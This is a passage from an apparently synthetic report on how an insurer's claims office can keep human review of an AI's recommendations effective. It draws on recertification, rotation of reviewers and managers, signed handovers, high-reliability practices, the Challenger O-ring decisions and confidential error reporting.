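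However, the reviewers' job is to catch the AI's mistakes, and a person who does well alone can do badly when working with it. In Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound experiment, physicians gave up correct answers after seeing the AI's advice, a problem that an unaided test would have missed. If performance recovers once people stop using AI, as Pedersen and colleagues' explanation suggests, a test taken after a week without it would also overstate how well they check its output in ordinary weeks.

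The claims office should test its reviewers both with and without the AI, even though some skills are no longer worth keeping. Few offices test whether their accountants can do long division, because accountants can rely on a calculator's arithmetic. But the claims office employs reviewers because its AI is sometimes wrong.

### A renewal for the claims office

The office could renew each reviewer's authorization every six months on the following evidence:

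| Part | What the reviewer does | Standard | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided claims | Decides 40 difficult settled claims with the recommendation hidden | 32 correct | Knowledge has faded or was never there |
| Planted errors | Nothing extra, since the office uses the last 30 plants | 19 caught | Weak attention, weak knowledge or too little time |
| Current version | Judges 10 recommendations typical of the newest version's mistakes | 8 correct | The reviewer doesn't know how this version fails |

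The 40 unaided claims take a reviewer nearly seven hours. For the whole team, that is about 270 hours a year, or a little over 1% of the time it spent on review at January's pace. A reviewer who decides 90% of such claims correctly has a 98% chance of passing, and one who decides 70% correctly has an 11% chance. The pass mark for planted errors fails about 1% of reviewers who catch 80% of them and about 99% of those who catch 40%, but it can't reliably distinguish reviewers who catch 80% from those who catch 65%. The airport research suggests that 30 results are far too few for a decision such as compulsory retraining, so a low score should first lead to a second set of planted errors.

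A reviewer who fails the test on unaided claims could keep working while a colleague approves each decision, practise on the types of claim they got wrong, and be tested on a new set a month later. The office should keep the answers as well as the scores, as nuclear employers do.

These individual tests can miss a decline that affects everyone. In the steady decline from 80% to 40%, reviewers catch an average of 71% of errors over the first six months, so a typical reviewer catches 21 of 30 planted errors and passes. About 17 of the 20 reviewers would be certified at the end of June, although by then they would be catching only 62% of errors. Pooling the reviewers' results for June would reveal the decline, because catching about 62 of 100 planted errors is too far below 80 to be bad luck.

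The arrangement therefore needs its own renewal, based on the office's results and signed by the director. The form should list the AI version, the types of claim, the number of reviewers and their daily workload, and show January's detection rate beside the latest one. The director could renew the arrangement for another six months, renew it for one month with a plan to restore checking, or let the authorization lapse.

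### Renewal before the expiry date

The cancer denial came on 9 March, eight days after version 4.2 of the AI went into use. With six-monthly renewals at the end of June and December, the director would have renewed the arrangement for an older version and would not have had to look at it again until the summer. Some events should therefore end the authorization early:

- the supplier changes the AI model;
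- the office starts using the AI for a new type of claim;
- the average workload exceeds 24 claims per reviewer per day;
- reviewers catch fewer than 70 of a month's 100 planted errors;
- a serious error reaches a patient.

If a supplier updates its model every two weeks, a full renewal after each update would be impractical. The office can instead run each new version on the same 500 settled claims and require a full renewal only if more than, say, five recommendations change. A senior reviewer would still check every changed recommendation, since a single one could be serious. The office could also use the mistakes among them in the test on the current version. This comparison could have exposed the misreading of exclusion 7(b) before it affected any patient, but only if the 500 claims included some under that exclusion. The office should therefore choose claims that cover every exclusion.

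### Cramming, easy tests and blame

People prepare for a test and then go back to their old habits. Someone who studies the policy exclusions for an exam at least remembers them for a while, but anyone can pay attention for one day. The design above avoids a test day. The planted errors come from ordinary work, and the office can spread the unaided claims over six months, mixing them with the claims for which the software already hides its recommendation. The version test still needs a date, because reviewers should pass it before they use the new version.

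If nearly everyone passes, the team may be excellent or the test may be too easy. The office can find out by giving the same test to new employees before they are trained. If most of them pass too, the certificate proves very little. The office should also check what happens to people who fail. A manager who is short of staff may let someone retake the same 40 claims until they pass, so the office should record every attempt. Otherwise, the final record will show a pass rate of 100%.

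A certificate can also be used against the person who holds it. After the cancer denial, the insurer could blame reviewer 14 for the mistake because they had passed the test in December, even though the test allowed enough time and didn't measure how they would do on a day with 48 claims. This is another way a reviewer can end up in the moral crumple zone. To guard against it, the certificate should state the conditions it is valid for, such as the AI version and the maximum workload. A manager who exceeds that workload then has to suspend the certificate or sign for the exception.

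### What the signature proves

Whether a renewal is a decision point depends on who signs and what the form tells them:

| Event | Date | Control | Notice | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director renews the arrangement on a form showing 62%, down from 80% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director renews on a form that says only "human review is in place" | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Manager certifies reviewer 14 after a sound pass | Yes | Over that reviewer's work | No | Weak |
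| Manager certifies reviewer 14 despite a failed test | Yes | Over that reviewer's work | Yes, about that reviewer | Yes, for that reviewer's claims |
| Reviewer 14 signs an application for renewal | Yes | Over their own claims | Only if they have seen poor results | Weak |

A director who signs a renewal form that omits the detection rate is still at fault for not asking how well the arrangement works. But an investigator can't show that the director knew the rate had fallen. Printing the rate directly above the signature line removes that doubt and takes almost no effort.

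If the director who signed at 62% had merely stopped the decline there, reviewers would have missed 76 errors in March instead of 120, so there is a little over a one in three chance that they would have caught the error in the cancer claim.

A renewal triggered by the new version could connect the director's decision to the denial much more closely. Suppose the comparison in February showed that version 4.2 was denying claims under exclusion 7(b) that the office had rightly paid, and the director authorized the new version anyway. Keeping the old version would almost certainly have prevented the denial, even if the reviewers were checking carelessly by then.

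## Rotating operators

Rotation, unlike recertification, changes who does the job. Organizations use it to give people a break from monotonous monitoring, to bring in someone who notices habits that insiders no longer see, and to expose what one person has concealed or neglected. These purposes need different schedules. A break can last ten minutes, a stand-in needs a couple of weeks to find out what a colleague has neglected, and auditors often keep a client for years before being replaced.

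### Rest from watching

*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) traces the case for rest to the Second World War, when radar operators began to miss submarines and aircraft after 30 to 45 minutes. Norman Mackworth then asked Royal Air Force observers to watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it jumped two positions instead of one. They missed more of these double jumps after the first half hour, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove this decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect.

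Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call the decline in vigilance one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, but after 75 years researchers still disagree about its cause. Observers may get worse at telling a signal from noise, demand more certainty before they report one, or briefly stop looking.

European rules limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of X-ray images before a ten-minute break or a change of task. The limit probably comes from laboratory research on vigilance, not from studies of baggage screening. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) tested the limit at an international airport for four months. In the trial, 22 screeners could work for up to an hour while 19 others kept to the limit. In the longer sessions, screeners' hit rate on projected weapons stayed stable at low and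 average workloads, and fell only when the workload was high and they sped up. Individual differences between screeners explained about 10% of the variation in hits, while time on task, workload, date and time of day together explained about 2%. Screeners could stop when they felt tired, and sessions averaged 35 minutes, so the trial can't show how screeners would perform if they had to work the full hour.

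Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found no vigilance decrement in English breast screening. They analyzed the mammograms of over a million women, read by 360 experts who chose their own pace and breaks. As the experts read through 200 women's mammograms without a break of 20 minutes or more, their cancer detection rate did not fall and they recalled fewer healthy women for unnecessary tests. Their average time per woman also fell from 74 to 55 seconds, so faster review is not proof of drift.

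Claims reviewers also set their own pace, and at ten minutes a file, a 20-minute limit would interrupt them after every second claim. Short rests are also unlikely to reverse an eleven-month decline, since the reviewers have had every night and weekend off. The office can check for fatigue within the day by comparing how many planted errors reviewers catch in the morning and in the late afternoon. For longer-term decline, Mitchell and colleagues suggest moving people between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, and using missed planted errors as a trigger for a move. A reviewer who decides claims without the AI every Friday would at least keep practising the skill needed for oversight.

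### A two-week absence

American bank supervisors want employees to be away for a different reason. Most internal fraud requires the offender to be there constantly to prevent detection. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (2025), which updates a 1996 text, therefore recommends at least two consecutive weeks' absence for people who can execute transactions or have access to the books. The absence works only if another employee does the person's daily work, the bank cuts off remote access, and nobody carries out instructions from the absent employee. A small bank may rotate assignments continuously instead. Managers must document any decision to grant a waiver.

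This would reveal less about a careless claims reviewer than about a dishonest trader, because a stand-in who takes over reviewer 14's queue sees new claims, not the ones reviewer 14 accepted last month. But the stand-in's override rate can still be informative. Suppose reviewer 14 has overridden 4% of recommendations for months, and the stand-in overrides 19 of the next 240, or about 8%. If the claims are similar, someone working at the old rate would have less than a 1 in 100 chance of overriding at least that many.

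The office would probably learn more by having someone else do the manager's job for two weeks while the manager is away. The stand-in might find that batch acceptance is still on after the holiday backlog, that the manager closed an audit finding by sending a reminder, or that an analyst reset the baseline on the override chart. If the stand-in has to report these things to the director, the director receives notice on a known date.

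People may also behave differently if they know a successor is coming. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, studied a bank that routinely reassigned its loan officers to different borrowers. Officers who anticipated a move reported more bad news about their borrowers, and their reports were more accurate. Admitting a problem damaged their careers less than having a successor expose it.

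### What new auditors notice

Much of the evidence on whether newcomers notice more problems comes from financial auditing. In the United States, the partner who leads a listed company's audit must hand it over after five years. *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017) examined 3,333 clients of six large audit firms between 2008 and 2014. On average, audit quality did not decline during a partner's five years, and there was little evidence that a new partner improved it. However, companies announced more corrections to earlier accounts in the two years after a change of partner, which could be because new partners found errors their predecessors had missed.

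Gipper and colleagues suggest that five years may be too short for quality to decline much. They also found signs that, at large clients, the next partner shadows the current one before taking over. This makes the transition smoother, but the newcomer may also learn the current partner's habits.

Replacing the whole audit firm seems to change an audit more than replacing only the partner. Federsel (2024), in *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations?*, compared audit reports from 29 European countries, where auditors must describe the matters that most needed their attention. These matters changed considerably when a new firm took over, but only slightly when a new partner from the same firm did. This shows that new firms looked in different places, but it doesn't show that they found more errors.

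Rotation can also make audits worse. *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation for Listed Companies* (De Jong, Hijink and in 't Veld, 2020) found a higher probability of errors in the first year after a Dutch company changed audit firms. Results conflict even where the law requires companies to change both partners and firms. Pettinicchio and colleagues (2021) found that a new partner appeared to improve audit quality and that a new firm brought no further improvement. *Short Horizon for Audit Partner and Audit Quality* (Mazza, Azzali and colleagues, 2026) found lower quality when partners had less time left with a client, and attributed this partly to poor transfer of unwritten knowledge from the previous partner.

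Moving reviewers between desks will therefore probably help the claims office little, because all 20 have learned the same habits. Someone from another insurer is more likely to ask why nobody opens the doctor's notes. The office could have that person decide 100 old claims before anyone explains how the team works, then train them in its policies so that they don't make new mistakes out of unfamiliarity.

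### Comparing reviewers on similar claims

Organizations can also use rotation to measure differences between people, if the schedule doesn't depend on the cases. State and federal supervisors in the United States take turns examining the same state-chartered banks for fixed periods. *Inconsistent Regulators*, a study of their ratings, found that federal supervisors downgraded banks about twice as often as state supervisors did. Since the timetable was set in advance, the banks' condition is unlikely to explain the difference. The ratings alone aren't enough to tell who was right, but the study also found more bank failures in states with more lenient supervision.

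The claims office can get a similar comparison by having its software assign claims to reviewers at random. If reviewers choose their own claims, one may override the AI less often because they pick simple dental claims. Under random assignment, everyone gets roughly the same mix of claims and AI errors. Unlike a control chart, which compares a reviewer with the past, this method compares reviewers in the same month, when they all use the same version of the AI.

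Return to the less accurate AI, which is wrong on 10% of claims, and suppose that reviewer 14 overrides 4% of recommendations while colleagues override 8%. The office needs enough claims to tell this gap from chance. In the table, the manager flags a reviewer at a threshold that someone who really overrides 8% would reach only about 1% of the time:

| Claims per reviewer | Expected overrides at 8% | Expected overrides at 4% | Flag at or below | Chance of a flag at 8% | Chance of a flag at 4% |
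|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (about four days) | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1.1% | 23% |
| 250 (about two weeks) | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0.9% | 58% |
| 500 (about a month) | 40 | 20 | 26 | 1.0% | 93% |

A month's claims are enough, although with 20 sound reviewers the manager would still flag somebody by mistake about once every five months.

The low rate could also mean that reviewer 14 makes fewer needless overrides. If colleagues needlessly override 2% of correct recommendations and reviewer 14 overrides none, that would explain 1.8 percentage points of the four-point gap (0.9 × 2%). Because the AI is wrong on only one claim in ten, the remaining 2.2 points would still mean that reviewer 14 catches the AI's errors at a rate 22 percentage points lower than colleagues do. The manager can check by having someone re-review a sample of the claims reviewer 14 accepted.

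### When everyone has drifted

Comparing reviewers with each other can't reveal drift that they all share. If the override rates of all 20 reviewers fall from 8% to 4%, reviewer 14 looks normal. If one colleague still overrides 8%, that person might look like the problem, and a manager who asks them to match the team would be pushing the last careful reviewer to be less careful.

The office needs a comparison group that hasn't drifted in the same way. Each month, a different pair of reviewers could work without seeing the AI's recommendations, so that everyone takes a turn every ten months. Together the pair would decide 1,000 randomly assigned claims. If they disagree with the AI on 90 of them, while their colleagues override about 40 per 1,000, the gap is far too large to be chance. Some of the 90 disagreements will be the pair's own mistakes, so a senior reviewer should check them.

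This group can reveal that reviewers have become less attentive, but it may not reveal that they have lost knowledge. If nobody in the office remembers how exclusion 7(b) works, the unaided pair will also get those claims wrong, and may well agree with the AI. An outside reviewer could catch this if they haven't spent the past year approving the same AI's recommendations at another insurer.

### A decline spread over several managers

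Rotation can make responsibility harder to trace. Suppose the insurer moves its claims managers every three months, and the detection rate falls steadily from 80% in January to 40% in December:

| Manager | Months | Detection rate in the first month | Detection rate in the last month |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | January to March | 80% | 73% |
| B | April to June | 69% | 62% |
| C | July to September | 58% | 51% |
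| D | October to December | 47% | 40% |

Each manager sees the rate fall by about seven points. With 100 planted errors a month, two months' rates often differ by that much by chance alone. Each successor may also take the rate they inherit as normal. A single manager in charge all year would have seen the rate halve. If the decline stops in December, the manager who takes over in January and is in charge when the cancer claim comes in won't have seen any decline.

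Managers who expect to leave soon may also have less reason to fix problems. *Costs of Job Rotation* (Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri, 2020) argues that rotation disciplines loan officers when their successors can prove what they find. If the information is too vague to verify, the bank can't tell whether to blame the officer or the successor, and either may neglect the work. The paper's data on individual loans show that rotation can hurt performance. A dated detection rate is easier to verify than a manager's impression that "the team seems a bit less thorough lately."

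### A signed handover

The insurer can prevent much of this by requiring the outgoing and incoming managers to sign a statement of the current condition of oversight. When B hands over to C on 1 July, it could record that:

- reviewers caught 62 of 100 planted errors in June, compared with 80 in January;
- each reviewer handles 24 claims a day;
- batch acceptance for low-value claims has been on since the holiday backlog, with no end date;
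- auditors have twice reported that reviewers don't open the doctor's notes.

On the first day, C is now told about an 18-point decline, instead of seeing only the next seven points. The form should give C a date, perhaps two weeks later, by which to act or ask the director for help. B also has to record the decline on the form before leaving. According to de Jong and colleagues, European law similarly requires an outgoing audit firm to prepare a handover file and give its successor access to all relevant information about the company and its latest audit.

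A handover depends on what the outgoing manager knows and is willing to admit. B may never have measured the detection rate, or may report only the best of the three months. The software should therefore fill in the figures. C should have a new set of planted errors run within two weeks and should be able to dispute the form. Hertzberg and colleagues' study of loan officers suggests that B will be more candid if B expects C to check.

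Like the override chart, the handover form needs a fixed baseline, so the office should print January's figure on every copy. If B compares June only with April, C will see that the rate fell from 69% to 62% but not how much it has changed since January.

Finally, C's signature proves that C was told about the decline, but it doesn't give C the power to fix it. If catching more errors requires giving each reviewer fewer claims, and only the director can hire staff, the insurer could blame C for a decline that began under someone else. C should be able to write on the form what the fix would require and send it to the director, who must reply by a set date.

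## High-reliability practices and reporting without blame

Planted errors, audits and signed handovers let someone outside the daily work discover that checking has weakened. An organization can also get the people doing the work to look for problems and report them. Researchers found this habit in high-reliability organizations, which run hazardous operations with few serious accidents. The claims office could copy it, but an investigator tracing responsibility needs names, and people admit mistakes most freely when nobody will use the admission against them.

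### Flight decks and the five principles

In the 1980s, American researchers asked why some dangerous workplaces had so few accidents. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) studied air traffic control, a Californian power company's grid and flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers. Later studies added nuclear power plants.

The aircraft carriers were the most surprising, because nearly the whole crew changes about every 40 months. Before each landing, sailors set four engines for the aircraft's weight so that the cables on deck will stop it, and up to a dozen people around the ship may be listening for a wrong setting. Experienced crew members estimated that the entire fleet had made six or seven serious setting errors in 20 years, or about one per million settings.

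On an aircraft carrier, even the most junior sailor on deck must halt flight operations on seeing certain dangers, without first asking a superior. Sailors face no penalty if they are wrong and often receive public praise if they are right. Crews were good at catching mistakes, but they kept no record of incorrect settings that someone fixed in time, so nobody could have checked whether near misses were becoming more common.

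Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe condensed such findings into five principles, which *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), a paper on AI agents, lists in their current form. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, describes the practices behind an earlier version. The claims office could translate them like this:

| Principle | Practice in hazardous work | Act in the claims office | What the record could show |
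|---|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Study near misses, and treat a lack of failures as a sign of poor vigilance | Investigate a wrong denial that a reviewer caught just in time | Who heard of the near miss, and when |
| Reluctance to simplify | Look for several explanations of the same event | Have someone argue that a lower override rate means drift before anyone credits the AI | Who chose the reassuring explanation, and why |
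| Sensitivity to operations | Keep a small group closely aware of what the system is doing | Have the manager decide ten ordinary claims a week | What the manager saw at first hand |
| Commitment to resilience | Practise dealing with surprises | Switch off the AI for one unannounced morning a quarter | How the office coped, and who knew |
| Deference to expertise | Let the person who knows most decide, whatever their rank | Let any reviewer suspend the AI for one type of claim | Who stopped the system and who restarted it |

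A near miss suggests that other errors may have gone unnoticed, though managers usually count it as a success because the reviewer caught the error. Reviewers who catch 80% of errors miss about one for every four they catch, while those who catch 40% miss about six. When a reviewer stops a wrong cancer denial in December, the manager therefore has good reason to search for others.

Letting reviewers suspend the system is also less disruptive than it sounds. Suppose a new reviewer notices on 3 March that version 4.2 misreads exclusion 7(b), and suspends every recommendation that relies on it. If 60 such claims arrive in the next week, deciding them without the AI takes ten hours. If the reviewer is right, the cancer denial of 9 March is never sent. The reviewer should not need proof to stop the system, but whoever restarts it should have to sign and give a reason, and that signature could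 be a decision point.

### Four years of O-ring decisions

NASA had many of these practices on paper. Contractors and managers reviewed every space shuttle flight at several levels, engineers recorded each anomaly, and named officials signed for the risks they accepted. On 28 January 1986, the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

The cause was a joint in one of the two booster rockets. Each joint had a pair of rubber O-rings to keep hot gas in, with the secondary ring as a backup for the primary. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, often called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the rings at all. Its report sets out how they responded when it did:

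| Date | What they learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eroded a primary ring in flight for the first time | Left it out of the top-level review for the next flight |
| December 1982 to March 1983 | The backup ring might not seal once the joint flexed | Reclassified the joint as having no reliable backup, then waived the rule that required one |
| February to March 1984 | Gas had eroded rings in two joints on one flight | Approved the next flight, "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion" |
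| January to February 1985 | On the coldest launch so far, gas had passed primary rings and heated a backup | Called the risk acceptable, and omitted temperature from the top-level summary |
| June to July 1985 | A primary ring in a nozzle joint had never sealed, and its backup had eroded | Imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for six flights in a row |
| December 1985 to January 1986 | Work on a solution was unfinished | Marked the problem as closed in the tracking system |

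Engineers supported these decisions with numbers. In 1984 they calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test showed that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing, a margin of about 5%. But a nozzle ring they inspected in June 1985 had lost 0.171 inches. They attributed the loss to a leak test done at too low a pressure, so they raised the test pressure, and the flights continued.

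On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F, but their managers overruled them. The flight records supported a stronger argument than the one the engineers made. Rings had suffered damage on all four flights with joints at 63°F or colder, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage was about 1 in 300. But the participants that evening compared only the damaged flights, among which no pattern was visible.

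### Signed waivers and a moving standard

The Rogers Commission concluded that NASA and Thiokol had accepted growing risks because they "got away with it last time". One of its members, the physicist Richard Feynman, compared this to Russian roulette.

In *Theorizing disaster*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (2004) recounts starting with a similar view. She was looking for a case of organizational misconduct and chose three apparent rule violations to study. She learned from NASA's own procedures that all three actions had followed the rules. Commission members had taken "waive" to mean "ignore", but at NASA a waiver was a signed document that allowed an exception after an extra review. A launch constraint was meant to trigger that review and did not by itself ground the shuttle.

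Vaughan found that the same sequence repeated from flight to flight. Engineers noticed damage, treated it as a possible danger, analysed it and reclassified it as an acceptable risk. When the next flight returned safely, the acceptance became a precedent. She named this process the normalization of deviance. Both managers and engineers took part, including the engineers who later opposed the launch. Concern about cost and schedule discouraged them from stopping to run long tests. People higher up saw little of the uncertainty, because day-long arguments at the lowest level of review were reduced to two pages and ten minutes by the top level.

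In *Rational choice situated action and the social control of organizations*, Vaughan calls the Challenger disaster a mistake rather than misconduct, and argues that nobody broke a rule in the launch decisions. The evidence for the first claim is strong, since people hiding a danger do not usually document it for years. The second claim is harder to accept because the Rogers Commission cites a written requirement to report launch constraints to the shuttle programme's managers in Houston. The Commission found that neither those managers nor the responsible official in Washington knew of the constraint or the six waivers.

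Dated decisions by identifiable people did not stop drift at NASA before the Challenger accident. NASA had plenty of them, and each signature made the next one easier. The same could happen in the claims office. Suppose the director may sign for any detection rate within five points of the last one accepted. Eight signatures could then lower the rate from 80% to 40% without breaking the rule. If the rule instead allowed five points below January's rate, the director could sign at 75% but would need someone else's approval to go lower. As with resetting a baseline, each new rate must be compared with the original standard.

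The office could also limit how often anyone may accept the same problem. NASA's waiver of its launch constraint was unusual the first time but routine by the sixth. The office could require new evidence for a second acceptance and the chief executive's signature for a third, so that repetition would draw attention to the problem instead of making it look normal.

### What the signatures proved afterwards

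The records were far more useful for attribution than for prevention. The four tests for a decision point give these results:

| Event | Date | Control | Notice | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official waives the backup rule, March 1983 | Yes | Yes | Partly, since managers still expected the backup to work in most cases | Yes |
| Booster project manager waives the constraint, July 1985 onwards | Yes | Yes | Yes, about the nozzle joint | Arguable, since a different type of joint failed |
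| Headquarters hears the history of erosion, August 1985 | Yes | Yes | Yes, though the briefing called it safe to fly | Yes |
| Head of space flight declares the shuttle ready, January 1986 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Shuttle projects manager keeps the engineers' concerns from senior levels, 27 January 1986 | Yes | Over the warning, not the launch | Yes | Yes |

Investigators could put precise questions to named people. The booster project manager, Lawrence Mulloy, confirmed that he had waived the constraint and had ultimate responsibility for the boosters' readiness. Stanley Reinartz, who managed the shuttle projects at the same NASA centre, confirmed deciding not to pass the engineers' concerns upwards. It was much harder to trace responsibility for the entry that closed the problem five days before the launch. Mulloy called it an error by "the people who do the problem assessment system".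 A Thiokol manager had requested the closure while his company was still looking for a solution, and he told the chairman he did so because he had been asked to.

According to *Power to Explore*, a history of that NASA centre, the Rogers Commission concluded that managers "had known (or should have known)" about the hazard. Those words cover two charges, recklessness and negligence. The signatures prove that someone accepted a risk, but not how large that person thought it was.

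Vaughan's work also shows the danger of reading such records with hindsight. NASA used the words "acceptable risk" for components throughout the shuttle, though they look damning on a chart of eroded rings. Fifteen working engineers took part in the discussion before the launch, but only the seven who had opposed launching testified in public. An investigator at the claims office could make the same mistake by reading only the director's notes on cancer claims. The director may have written "noted, no action" on 200 reports that month and been right about most of them.

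Vaughan accepts that people must answer for the harm they cause, but argues that punishment leaves the pressures in place for whoever takes the job next. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had opposed the launch, read her draft and objected, "You make us sound like puppets." He had a point, because people who argued against the launch clearly had some choice. But the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 supports Vaughan's argument about the pressures. Columbia broke up after foam from its fuel tank had damaged a wing. Foam had fallen off on earlier flights, and NASA had treated it as a maintenance issue. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that a woman in tears told Vaughan, "I can't believe we did this again," at a NASA lunch after the investigation.

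### Drift that nobody signs

At NASA, people formally approved each change in the standard, but in most offices practice moves away from the procedure without anyone approving it. Scott Snook, a former military engineer, called this practical drift, "the slow steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure".

His example is a 1994 accident in which two US fighter jets patrolling northern Iraq shot down two US Army helicopters and killed all 26 people aboard. As *Rasmussen and practical drift* recounts, the equipment that identifies friendly aircraft partly failed, the fighter pilots mistook the helicopters for Iraqi ones, and communication with controllers on a radar aircraft was poor. The forces in the area also coordinated badly, and responsibility was spread across them. It was difficult to establish who was responsible. The Air Force court-martialled one officer, a controller on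 the radar aircraft, who was acquitted.

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen explained why such drift tends to go in one direction. He pictured an organization working inside three boundaries, beyond which it goes out of business, gives its staff more work than they can do, or has accidents. Managers push away from the financial boundary and workers push away from the workload boundary, so both groups push the organization towards accidents. In the claims office, everyone noticed the backlog and the long days, but nobody had a figure for missed errors. A planted-error score would show them roughly where the accident boundary is.

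That boundary is blurred, and it can move. An insurer whose AI supplier releases a worse version has moved closer to harm even if its reviewers work as before. Drift is also often less harmful than Rasmussen's picture suggests. Erik Hollnagel, another safety researcher, argues that when people vary how they work, they usually drift towards success, because they are learning to cope with uncertainty. A reviewer who stops reading irrelevant pages and reads the doctor's notes twice has departed from the procedure but improved the checking.

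### Perrow, Sagan and the problem of luck

After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that some systems will eventually fail catastrophically however well people run them. These systems are complex, so small faults combine in ways nobody predicted, and tightly coupled, so one fault leads to the next before anyone can step in. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that Perrow attributed some disasters to serious failures of management instead.

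The claims office is loosely coupled as long as denial letters wait until six o'clock. It would become more tightly coupled if the AI sent each denial immediately and a hospital's software then cancelled the patient's appointment. Defenders of high-reliability theory reply that organizations can manage even tight coupling. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) summarizes their answer, which is to centralize goals and culture while letting people on the spot make decisions.

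Scott Sagan tested the two theories on the safety of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found more support for Perrow's. One of his cases, from the Cuban missile crisis, shows how a safeguard can nearly cause the kind of accident it is meant to prevent. A guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin the wrong alarm rang, and pilots of nuclear-armed interceptors prepared to take off until an officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

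Extra safeguards can also weaken the ones already in place. If a claims reviewer catches 60% of errors, two working independently should catch 84%. But if each checks less carefully because a colleague will also look, and so catches only 35%, together they catch 58%, slightly less than one careful reviewer.

Another objection is that researchers identified reliable organizations by their results, which may partly reflect luck, especially when accidents are rare. Before Challenger, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. Even if the chance of disaster had been 12% per flight, 24 safe flights in a row would have happened about one time in 20. A researcher choosing reliable organizations to study in December 1985 could have included the shuttle programme.

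*Organizing for Reliability* adds that the original research covered only parts of organizations, which may not have represented the whole. Flight operations, for example, are only one of a carrier's jobs. Rochlin and colleagues mention in a note that the USS Enterprise, one of the ships they studied, had recently run aground off San Diego. The five principles may still be useful, but a claims office can't assume they work just because aircraft carriers use them. It should measure its detection rate before and after adopting them.

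### Hospitals and AI systems

Hospitals have tried hardest to copy these practices. In the United States, APSF (2003) used its patient-safety newsletter to explain to anaesthetists how decisions on Navy ships move down to the lowest level that can carry them out. Cincinnati Children's Hospital trained its staff to prevent errors, changed how it investigated them and involved managers more in safety. Its rate of serious safety events fell from 0.9 to 0.3 per 10,000 patient-days. But the hospital changed many things at once and had no comparison group, so it is unclear which practice helped or how much the rate would have fallen anyway.

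The number of reported mistakes is an even poorer guide. When Amy Edmondson compared hospital units in the 1990s, those with better leadership and teamwork had higher rates of detected medication errors. She attributed this to nurses there being more willing to talk about mistakes. If reports of near misses in the claims office rise from five a month to 30, checking may have got worse, or people may have started to trust the manager. Planting errors and counting how many are caught can help show which has happened.

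In a 2018 note, Dietterich made an early attempt to apply the theory to AI. He argued that people and AI together should form a high-reliability organization, and that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organization can't achieve this. His example was face recognition. At 15 public events, South Wales Police's system correctly flagged 234 wanted people and raised 2,451 false alarms. Officers at an event could check every alarm carefully, which an officer with a body camera could not do while facing someone who might be armed.

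Dietterich also proposed that AI should monitor the human team for complacency and be able to halt operations. In the claims office, software could suspend recommendations whenever the average review time fell below three minutes. This would catch drift that nobody reports, and a person would have to decide whether to restart. But reviewers could game the limit, or begin to rely on the software to catch their carelessness. Dietterich offered the idea as a research direction and reported no experiment.

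More recent work applies the principles to the AI agents themselves. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) draws on them for managing agents, and *The Six Sigma Agent* treats consensus among several AI outputs as a form of deference to expertise. This is a loose use of the term, since deference on a carrier means that an admiral gives way to a sailor who has seen something the admiral hasn't. Models that share a blind spot can all agree on the wrong answer. *The Six Sigma Agent* also warns that high reliability may lead people to rely too much on automation, and says human oversight remains essential. This is Bainbridge's irony again, since making the agents more reliable gives their overseers less practice.

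### Reports that nobody can punish

All five principles depend on people saying what went wrong. American aviation encourages this through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run for the regulator, the FAA, since 1976. Pilots had been reluctant to admit mistakes to the FAA, which could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, collects the reports.

A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude, for example, describes what happened on a form with a detachable strip for name and contact details. NASA date-stamps the strip, returns it to the pilot, and removes identifying details from the report before sharing it. If the FAA learns of the violation from another source, the pilot can use the strip to avoid a fine or suspension. This protection applies only if the violation was inadvertent, the pilot sent the report within ten days, and the FAA had not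 found another violation by the pilot in the previous five years. It does not cover accidents or crimes.

The FAA can still formally find that the pilot broke a rule. The system limits punishment and keeps the report itself from becoming evidence, but people can still use radar data or other evidence to establish responsibility. The claims office could make a similar promise. A reviewer who reports accepting a claim without reading it would not be disciplined for that lapse, but the log would still record who accepted the claim and how long it took.

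Confidential reporting is weak at detecting drift because people can report only what they notice, and reviewers often don't notice that they have stopped checking, for example when they no longer think of opening certain files. It will still bring in accounts of near misses, such as "I nearly approved this denial", and reasons that no log contains, such as a summary screen that hides the exclusion.

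### Error, risk-taking and recklessness

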